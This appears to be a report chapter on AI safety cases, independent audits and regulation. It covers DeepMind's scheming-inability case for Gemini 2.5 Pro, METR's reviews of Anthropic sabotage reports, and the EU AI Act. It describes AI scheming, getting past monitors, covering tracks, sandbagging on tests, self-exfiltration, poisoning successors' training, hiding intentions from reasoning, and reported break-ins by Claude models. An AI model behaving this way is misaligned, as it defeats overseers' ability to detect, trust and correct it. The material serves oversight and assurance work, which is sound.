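A reviewer notices that the agent also handles customer complaints and can issue refunds through a card company, which does not use the gateway. This second payment route rebuts sub-claim 1. The permissions list missed it because the list covered only the bank. Staff sent all 2,000 test payments through the gateway, so the tests would have passed whether or not another route existed. Both probabilities in the formula are therefore about 1, and the tests have a weight of zero as evidence against a second route. Suppose instead that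 a search of all the company's payment accounts would find a second route nine times in ten if one existed. If the search found none, that result would have a weight of (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1), or 0.82.

The reviewer tries a $12,000 refund in a test copy of the system, and it goes through, so the top claim was false. Engineers have to send refunds through the gateway, repeat the tests, and search for a third route.

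**Inattentive approvers.** The log shows that one officer approved 240 payments in an afternoon, typically within three seconds. The log is accurate, but it records clicks, which don't show that anyone compared the payment with the invoice. This undercuts the step from the evidence to sub-claim 3. To measure the problem, the company slips 100 altered invoices into the queue, and officers approve 30 of them. The company then limits each officer to 40 requests a day and makes them type in the amount from the invoice. In a second trial, they approve 3 of 100.

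Those three undermine the word "never". The company could weaken the claim to say that an officer clicked "approve", which is true but much less reassuring, or it could accept a residual risk. If the agent gets one large payment in 1,000 wrong, and officers miss 3 percent of its errors, about 3 large payments in 100,000 will be both wrong and approved. The finance director might reasonably sign off on that risk. But the estimate assumes that the agent's own mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones, which is a new doubt that somebody should record.

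In June the vendor replaces the model inside the agent. The fingerprints in the test report belong to the March version, so the update undermines the evidence for sub-claim 4 and for anything else that depended on the old model. A good response is to have the gateway refuse payments from any version not on an approved list, and to state in the case which tests each kind of change requires. A new model would not affect the review of the gateway's code, because the $10,000 rule is outside the model, but it would require another search for payment routes, since a new version of the agent may have new tools.

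Small doubts add up quickly in a safety case. If the company is 95 percent sure of each of the four sub-claims and the two assumptions, and they are independent, it can be only 0.95⁶, or 74 percent, sure of the top claim. But such numbers are unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods of calculating confidence in safety cases and found that all could give implausible results. There is also no agreed point at which evidence becomes sufficient. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They found no such threshold in Bloomfield and Rushby's work and suggested that any threshold probably depends on the use.

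### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It is an "inability" case: if the model lacks the necessary skills, nobody has to prove that its aims are good. The argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and how people are running and watching it.
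2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

If the first two statements are true, the third follows. A critic has to show that one of them is false, badly supported or unclear.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes how six outside reviewers tried to assess the case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-created. Google DeepMind clarified the case's top claim before they began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents.

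The reviewers' first difficulty was that the safety case did not define "severe harm". Another Google DeepMind paper described it as harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers could not assess a claim with no threshold, so they set one at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The top claim was also worded too broadly. It covers severe harm of any kind, but the text discusses harm through scheming by a model the company uses internally.

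The case also had no model of the deployed system. The reviewers drew up a plausible one with eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the system's actions. Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model. This matters because the other components could supply what the language model lacks. It can learn how its overseers work from a prompt or a stored memory, and a chain of individually harmless actions can escape notice even if no single step is stealthy.

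The tests overlapped too. Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to realize that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They found two of the five stealth tests informative, one that required the model to cover its tracks and one that required it to get past an automated monitor. They judged the evidence moderate for the narrow claim that the model does badly on these tasks and weak for the claim that it lacks the underlying abilities in real use. A model that recognizes a test might also do badly on purpose.

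The reviewers' most interesting challenge was to the first premise. Google DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth, equal to that of the stealthiest people, to cause it. The reviewers responded with two accidents. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, a software installation mistake at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, because people at both companies had access to a powerful system and the usual controls failed.

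The CrowdStrike case is enough to refute the premise as written. Knight Capital is a weaker example, since its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Google DeepMind could also reply that it meant deliberate sabotage, and that neither case was deliberate. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, which fits this narrower premise better, because a trader there concealed unauthorized bets that cost the bank about €4.9 billion in 2008. In any case, a scheming model might need only one bad change that looks like an ordinary mistake.

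None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers do not say it was. They could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on release or had published it as research. If it was research, they held it to a standard it was not meant to meet. They also praised it as unusually explicit, and the company had indeed already named ten of the 20 defeaters in their list. But it had not resolved those ten or explained why the remaining risk was acceptable, so the case is unfinished under Assurance 2.0.

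It is less clear how much Assurance 2.0 itself contributed. The reviewers, especially the more experienced ones, had noticed many of the problems on their first, unstructured reading. They found the process of formally weighing the evidence useful, but not the results. The structure Google DeepMind had provided was perhaps more important, because the CrowdStrike example is an effective objection only when a company has written down the premise it contradicts.

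### Nimrod and the search for confirmation

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page on *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

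Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. Passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* attribute this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who wrote the safety case were documenting a conclusion they already believed. Haddon-Cave later told an oil industry conference, in a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, that the exercise had produced a lot of paper describing the aircraft as safe when it plainly was not.

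Critics think safety cases tend to encourage confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argues that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest. They also often start after the design is finished, when a serious problem is expensive to fix. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the result as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to improve it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce. Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism, though they reject the idea that authors write safety cases only at the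 end of development.

Supporters of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge. If an engineer writes that "no fuel can reach a hot pipe" on the Nimrod, a mechanic can check the claim, whereas a feeling that the aircraft is safe is hard to refute. The Haddon-Cave inquiry did not reject safety cases, and it found that one prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

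This reply seems right, but it holds only if somebody challenges the case in time. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser and still went badly wrong. The review of the Gemini case was thorough, but it appeared almost a year after the case, much too late to be a check on the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case's claims extended to the model's immediate successors for only four months.

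Several safety engineers have tried to make challenging the safety argument part of writing it. Hawkins proposes that authors stop after each new layer of the argument to look for challenges, while designers can still change the system. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could write a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe. A countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The Gemini reviewers wrote three, on the tests, human oversight and the lack of evidence about the organization.

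But a search for defeaters can also become mere paperwork. A developer could list a dozen weak doubts, dismiss them all and present the list as proof of rigor. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) find that engineers still record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out the reasons for dismissing them. They surveyed 46 papers and propose 16 items that a record, or card, should contain. These include who raised the doubt and with what expertise, which version of the system it concerns, how serious it is, what risk remains, and what change should reopen it. Staff installing the payment agent's June update would learn from such a card that the second payment route needs to be checked again. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two example systems but not yet with working auditors.

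### What AI developers left out of the older method

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers borrowed the name and diagrams of the safety case without much of the engineering behind them. These critics come from safety engineering, so they have some stake in its methods, but their examples are specific.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases. In older industries, a safety case starts with the first design and continues until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly deal with the moment of release, and many say only that the developer looked for dangerous behavior and did not find it. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that nobody would accept a lack of crashes in testing as sufficient reason to consider it safe.

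Engineers make those decisions in order. They list the hazards in a log and first try to eliminate each one. If they cannot, they make it less likely or less harmful. Then they document the remaining risk, and a named person decides whether to accept it. The safety case for the payment agent skipped the attempt at elimination. It covered whether the controls on a powerful agent would work, although the company might have removed much of the hazard by letting the agent only draft payments and having staff send them.

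Some AI safety cases also leave out the argument linking evidence to claims, even though the purpose of a safety case is to make that reasoning visible. Feakins and colleagues cite one that puts the evidence directly below the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without explaining why the evidence is enough. The Gemini reviewers found the same fault.

The older method has its own difficulty with the most extreme risks. British safety law requires companies to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. This works for an insulin pump or a chemical plant. But if there is even a slight chance that a model could cause a global catastrophe, almost no cost looks disproportionate, and the rule no longer sets a clear stopping point. Feakins and colleagues believe that careful assessment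 of each context can make the principle workable. They also say that regulators, users and developers should all help decide how much risk to tolerate. For frontier AI, the developer still makes most of that decision and also writes the safety case.

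## The view that independent auditors need deep access

The six outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case found weak steps in its argument, but they worked mostly from public documents and had to guess what the deployed system looked like. Advocates of independent audit think outsiders will face these limits, however good the documents and arguments become, until companies give some of them inside access.

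Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, and they agree with developers that some details are too dangerous or too commercially valuable to publish. But if a company publishes only what is safe, the public has to take its word for the rest. Investors have the same problem with company accounts. They don't read a firm's invoices, so they rely on an accountant who has read some of them and signs an opinion.

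Secrecy will probably become a bigger obstacle. Companies use some models only internally, where no customer can test them. As criminals and foreign governments misuse AI more, developers may publish less about its dangerous abilities. When a system is made of several interacting models, its final answer also shows little about how the system produced it. A capable model might also perform badly on purpose when tested.

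Several of the proposal's authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from it, much as developers stand to benefit from self-assessment.

### What the audit covers

Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" for work in which independent experts verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification determines whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to build a model. Evaluation against a standard can also find problems that the company has made no claims about.

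"Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The proposal leaves out companies that only build products on other companies' models, and most models that anyone can download. The model supplier for the city's heating-subsidy assistant might therefore get a frontier audit, but the assistant's vendor would not, so someone would still have to check the assistant itself.

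Auditors would look at four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development or fraud.
- Unintended behavior, such as an agent permanently deleting important files.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data.
- "Emergent social phenomena", meaning harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

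Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The list covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI or did little harm. It deliberately omits slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they leave their thinking to machines.

The audit should cover the whole company because, as the "abstraction errors" described earlier show, an unsafe organization can have a sound model. Auditors would therefore examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and systems. Hardware records can reveal undisclosed work. Suppose a company owns 100,000 AI chips and can account for 97 percent of their use in a given month. The missing 3 percent equals 3,000 chips running all month, which limits the size of any hidden training run. Examining governance helps auditors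 decide how much to trust the company's documents. For example, a risk assessment is less reliable if its author had two days to write it and a manager who had already announced the launch.

### One claim, three kinds of access

Suppose a developer claims that its filter against questions about biological weapons is active for all users. In fact, staff have switched it off for 12 research customers, and an old phone app connects to the model without going through the filter.

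With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the answers. Suppose she opens 300 accounts and sends a test question from each, and the system refuses all 300. If her accounts were a random sample of users, she could be 95 percent confident that the filter covered at least 99 percent of users, which could still leave a million of the 100 million users uncovered. But her sample is not random, because she cannot sign up as one of the research customers and the company no longer offers the old app to new users. She also can't tell whether the filter blocked her questions or the model itself refused them.

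Gray-box access also gives the auditor some of the system's internals and records. She can turn the filter off in a test copy to see whether the model then answers. She can read the filter's settings, which list the 12 exempt customers, and draw her own sample of requests from the company's logs. But the old app does not write to those logs, so she still misses the app.

White-box access lets her examine every internal part, including the code that directs requests and the list of programs that connect to the model, which is how she finds the app. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would not help her check this claim, because they contain no information about which users the filter covers. Even with white-box access, she depends on the company's list of servers. If an engineer has put a copy of the model on an unlisted machine, the auditor may never see it.

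Even if the claim were true, it would be modest, because a filter can be active for every user and still miss a third of the dangerous questions.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much confidence it deserves. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the conclusion can support | Feasible? |
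|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of what the company states | Standard tests found no glaring problem in one system | Yes, with early examples |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, decision records, full safety cases, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Early to mid-2026, after work on confidentiality and methods |
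| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | That nobody has found an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | The company is keeping an agreement even if it has tried to cheat | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

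The dates for the top two levels assume large investments that had not begun when the proposal appeared. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and its most obvious use would be an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-2 and below, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch fraud. An AAL-2 audit would probably find the 12 exempt customers if staff had forgotten to mention them, but might miss them if staff had deleted them from the settings until the audit ended.

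Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates loose and very uncertain. A company that spends billions on computing could easily afford any of these audits, but a small startup might drop a product rather than pay for even the cheapest.

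The proposal describes AAL-1 as black-box access, but AAL-1 includes the model's written reasoning and its raw scores for possible next words, which the proposal's own glossary classes as gray-box. The proposal also acknowledges that some other professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. A customer should therefore check what the auditor saw as well as the grade.

### From the contract to the expiry date

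Suppose the developer with the filter hires a firm for an AAL-2 audit. The contract sets the scope, which can determine the result. If the scope covers only the public website, the auditor will find neither the exempt customers nor the old app, and the company can truthfully advertise a clean audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something.

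The auditor next writes down her criteria. She might decide, for example, that a single working route around the filter would make this claim false. She sets the criteria before testing so that nobody can choose an easier test after seeing the results, which is also why medical researchers register their trials in advance. Criteria can come from law, published standards or the company's own policies, but no detailed and generally accepted set exists for frontier AI, so for now an auditor may have to judge a company mostly by its own promises.

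She then confirms that she is testing the version customers use, repeats some of the company's tests, reads the settings and logs, and interviews staff about how they grant exemptions. The company agrees not to keep her test questions or train its models on them. If it refuses her access to something without a good reason, she should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

The company sees a draft before publication so that it can correct factual errors. Suppose it shows that two of the 12 exempt customers closed their accounts in the spring. The auditor checks this and changes the number to 10. The company also asks her to call the exemptions insignificant, and she refuses. She records both requests and her answers in her file, and an arbitrator can settle any remaining disputes.

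The final report gives the scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. It might find that the filter covered every sampled request from the public website but that the claim about "all users" was false. The board receives the full version, and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the auditors' expertise, how the company chose and paid them, what access and resources they had, and what would make the findings obsolete. Reports often omit these details. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 to 2 on how fully they gave each kind of information. The average was 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment.

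The conclusion should expire when the facts behind it change. In this example, the report would name the filter version and routing rules it covers, and a change to either would suspend the conclusion until someone rechecked it. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring settings automatically and continuously. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Repeating the old tests may therefore not be enough.

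### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues count a 2025 review by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit where three of them work, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which judged the risk of sabotage to be very low and described the exercise as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose.

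METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered nine ways Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might contribute to a catastrophe on its own initiative. A model might, for example, poison its successors' training data, copy itself out of the company's computers, or distort decisions inside a government. The review did not cover people using Claude to make weapons, or Anthropic's safety as a whole.

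Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a critical review by its own staff, and sample data from its tests of the model's behavior. METR then asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability, and to give more detail on five points.

One of these questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses points for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Someone with only the public version probably could not have prompted that correction.

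An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. After Anthropic's revisions, the list was down to 12, three of them significant. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal bad intentions, since the model might recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

METR still had to take a lot on trust. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its list, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much compute successive models had used. Anthropic could review the text before publication to protect confidential information, but made no changes. METR judged the redactions in the public report reasonable, which is useful to readers who cannot see the redacted material.

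A second round, on Claude Opus 4.6, shows how the correction step works. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared its draft on February 11. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on March 3. METR reviewed each version separately, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic addressed.

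METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, but more hesitantly. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show a limit on the model's ability to work alone, and METR did not think the survey would reliably catch a worrying new capability. METR was also "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. It admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That public use is reasonable evidence about the model, but it was not available to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

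Anthropic could also veto publication of this second review, a power METR hopes to remove from future agreements. With such a veto in place, readers of a favorable review can't be sure that an unfavorable one would have been published. But Anthropic had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it never came out.

When METR (2026) announced the two reviews, it promised another update if the public report differed in ways that affected its opinions. METR (2026) made the same promise in May about its review of another Anthropic report, on the risk of AI automating research. Such a promise is an early, manual form of the expiry rule, although it covers changes to the report and not to the model.

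### Checking without full disclosure

Deep access creates a security risk, because an auditor who holds a copy of a frontier model, or knows exactly how its filters work, is an attractive target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues discuss several ways to let auditors check a claim while taking away as little sensitive information as possible.

The simplest way to give auditors deep access securely is to have them work at the company's premises or on its locked-down computers. When two companies consider a merger, they often let a small "clean team" study sensitive files in a closed environment and report only its conclusions. An AI company could also divide the work so that no single auditor learns everything. This approach works with existing tools, but it requires background checks and a lot of staff time. The company may also be able to watch which tests the auditors run and prepare its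 next model for them.

Trusted hardware can let an auditor test a model without seeing it and without showing the developer the test questions. Some chips have a secure enclave, a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer and the auditor first agree on a testing program. The chip loads it and signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying exactly what it has loaded. Once both sides have checked the signature, the developer sends in its encrypted model, the auditor sends in encrypted test questions, and only the agreed results come out.

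OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried such a method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Frontier models would need much more efficient methods. An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it. Supporting the claim about "all users" would require an attestation from every server that answers customers, and somebody would have to know how many of those servers there are. Both sides have to trust the chip too, which is why AAL-4 includes taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

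Cryptographic proofs depend less on hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer could publish a "commitment" to its filter, a kind of digital fingerprint that would expose any later substitution. For each request, the developer's computers could then generate a proof that the committed filter had checked it. Anyone could verify the proof without seeing the filter or trusting an auditor.

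Generating such proofs takes much more computation than the work they describe, and Brundage and colleagues say the proofs are not yet efficient enough for practical use at scale. They give no price for either proofs or enclaves. A proof also covers only a claim that someone chose in advance. Requests through the old phone app would generate no proofs, so an auditor would notice the gap only if they knew about those requests.

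Incomplete information is the hardest problem for all these methods. An employee could carry a model out of a data center on a USB stick, and no test of the remaining copy would reveal that. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking computing use with tamper-evident records and rewarding employees who report hidden systems. The rewards are probably more practical for now.

### Rules for independence

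An auditor with full access may still go easy on a company that pays her. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounting frauds went on despite professional audits, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They propose rules on several points:

- Auditors publish their financial ties to the company and the terms of the audit, and their fee never depends on the result.
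- People who move between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction, wait for a "cooling-off" period before working on that company's audits.
- Lead auditors own no shares in the company, and other members of the team disclose any they hold.
- Audit firms keep audits strictly separate from consulting and do not rely on one client for too much of their income.
- An accreditation program certifies basic competence, with further qualifications in fields such as biosecurity.

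Some of these rules will be hard to apply in such a small field. Other professions often limit income from one client to 10 or 15 percent. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15 percent, and there are few frontier developers. Many of the best-qualified people used to work for those companies and still own shares they cannot easily sell. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor, and accept that the limit on income may have to be higher than in other professions.

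They also want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI body would set standards, subject to government approval. It could repeat audits to check their results and withdraw bad auditors' accreditation. It would need new legislation to have much power, though three American states have already laid the legal groundwork for audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

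The least settled part of the proposal is who should pay for audits. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Customers in regulated industries could also pay, or a regulator could run a fund financed by a levy on all developers. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. The main exception they cite is an experiment with pollution audits in India, in which auditors reported more truthfully when officials assigned them to factories at random and paid them from a central fund.

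A levy would change who pays for assessments, but it should also come with a right of access that the company cannot withdraw. METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, but the companies it assesses give it access and free use of models. If a company could shut out an assessor after a harsh report, the assessor would have a reason to be lenient even if it was not paid.

Few of these protections exist yet. The signatories of the White House accord have until December 31, 2026, to hire their external auditors, as Stan reported, so they will probably choose the auditors, pay them and negotiate the terms themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed outside assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This could happen if a company picked its auditor, limited the audit to its safest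 product and published only a favorable summary.

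## The view that public authorities should set and enforce standards

Supporters of public rules think voluntary arrangements such as the White House accord leave too much to the companies' discretion, however good the documents, safety cases or audits are. They want a legislature or regulator to set requirements for all developers and penalize those that don't meet them.

### What voluntary assurance leaves out

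A voluntary scheme covers only the companies that agree to join. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, and a developer that enters the market next year need not sign either. California's legislature noticed a milder form of this problem when it passed its frontier AI law, SB 53. *California SB 53* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the legislature's finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

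In a voluntary scheme, the company under assessment also picks the criteria, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company faces no penalty under the scheme for leaving it in place. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's list includes measurement standards and a duty to fix deficiencies.

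Governments already regulate many other products this way. American carmakers must meet federal safety standards, one of which requires a passenger car's brakes to stop it from 100 kilometers an hour within 70 meters under test conditions. Each manufacturer certifies its own cars and doesn't need government approval before selling a model. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys cars from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall. The company does most of the testing and certification, as the developers' view recommends, but the government sets the standard.

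Nobody can yet write such a short requirement for a language model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* points out that researchers still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Lawmakers have therefore mostly regulated how companies manage, document and report risks, and have said much less about how safe a system must be.

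### How the European Union checks a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the methods of product safety law to AI. If the city with the heating-subsidy assistant were in the EU, the vendor would be the "provider" and have most of the duties, while the city would be a "deployer" and have fewer. The vendor would have to complete seven steps.

1. It works out the system's risk class. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and leaves most others with light duties or none. "High-risk" systems fall between these. They include AI in certain products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, and AI for purposes on a list that covers hiring, policing, border control and eligibility for public benefits. The assistant probably belongs on that list. If it only explained the rules and an officer decided every case, the vendor could argue otherwise, but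 it would have to document its reasons.
2. It runs a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. Staff identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds that they set beforehand. One obvious risk is that the assistant wrongly turns lodgers away.
3. It writes the technical documentation that Annex IV of the Act prescribes. This covers the system's purpose, design, training data, human oversight, limits and later changes, with signed and dated test reports. The vendor keeps it for ten years.
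4. It sets up a quality management system, which consists of written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reports, and names the people responsible for each.
5. Someone assesses whether all of this meets the Act. For most purposes on the list, including benefits, the provider does this itself. A notified body, which is an independent assessor that a national authority has approved, must examine some biometric systems, such as face recognition. AI in products follows the procedure for the product, so notified bodies examine many medical devices.
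6. The vendor signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system or its documents, and registers the system in an EU database.
7. After the sale it monitors how the system performs and reports serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. A substantial change, such as a new purpose, requires a new assessment.

National authorities can demand the documents, order corrections, and take a system off the market. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and for a large company the limit is the higher of the two. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

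This procedure gives less assurance about the assistant than its seven steps might suggest, because nobody outside the vendor has to check before launch that the assistant meets the legal requirements. The Act also requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure, so the vendor has to decide whether 95 percent is good enough and defend that choice if an authority questions it.

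Harmonized standards are meant to fill in some of the detail. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a provider who follows them meets the corresponding parts of the Act. The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and the first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, did so only in October 2025.

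Largely because of this delay, the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties. They now apply to systems used for the listed purposes from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI in products from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2027. Until the duties apply, a resident whom the assistant wrongly turns away cannot rely on any of the seven steps.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

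An AI vendor may advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 for managing AI within an organization. To get one, the vendor needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, a procedure for assessing risks and effects on the public, internal audits, and regular reviews by management. An outside certifier reads the documents, visits to see whether staff follow them, and typically returns every year while the certificate is valid, which is three years.

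The certificate is useful evidence that the vendor will notice complaints and deal with them. But the standard contains no test of the assistant and no minimum accuracy. A vendor could follow its procedures, decide that 80 percent accuracy is acceptable, and keep its certificate. The certificate may also cover only part of the vendor's business, so a buyer should read the scope printed on it.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned the certificate, and in 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems. The break-ins do not show that the certifier made a mistake, because it certified how Anthropic manages AI and did not predict what its models would do.

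An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act. The standard gives companies a lot of freedom to set their own objectives for AI, while the Act is about risks to the people a system affects. This is one reason the European standards bodies are writing a separate standard on quality management.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

If the vendor rents its model from a large developer, that developer also has duties. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on their models the information they need, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

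The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Companies can use a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Under the code, they should bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

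These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can restrict a model or order its recall, and it can fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI.

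METR needed Anthropic's consent to see unpublished material, whereas a developer in the EU cannot lawfully refuse the Commission. But the Commission does not have to evaluate every model, so the public can learn very little about a particular model's safety from the absence of a fine.

### Three American state laws

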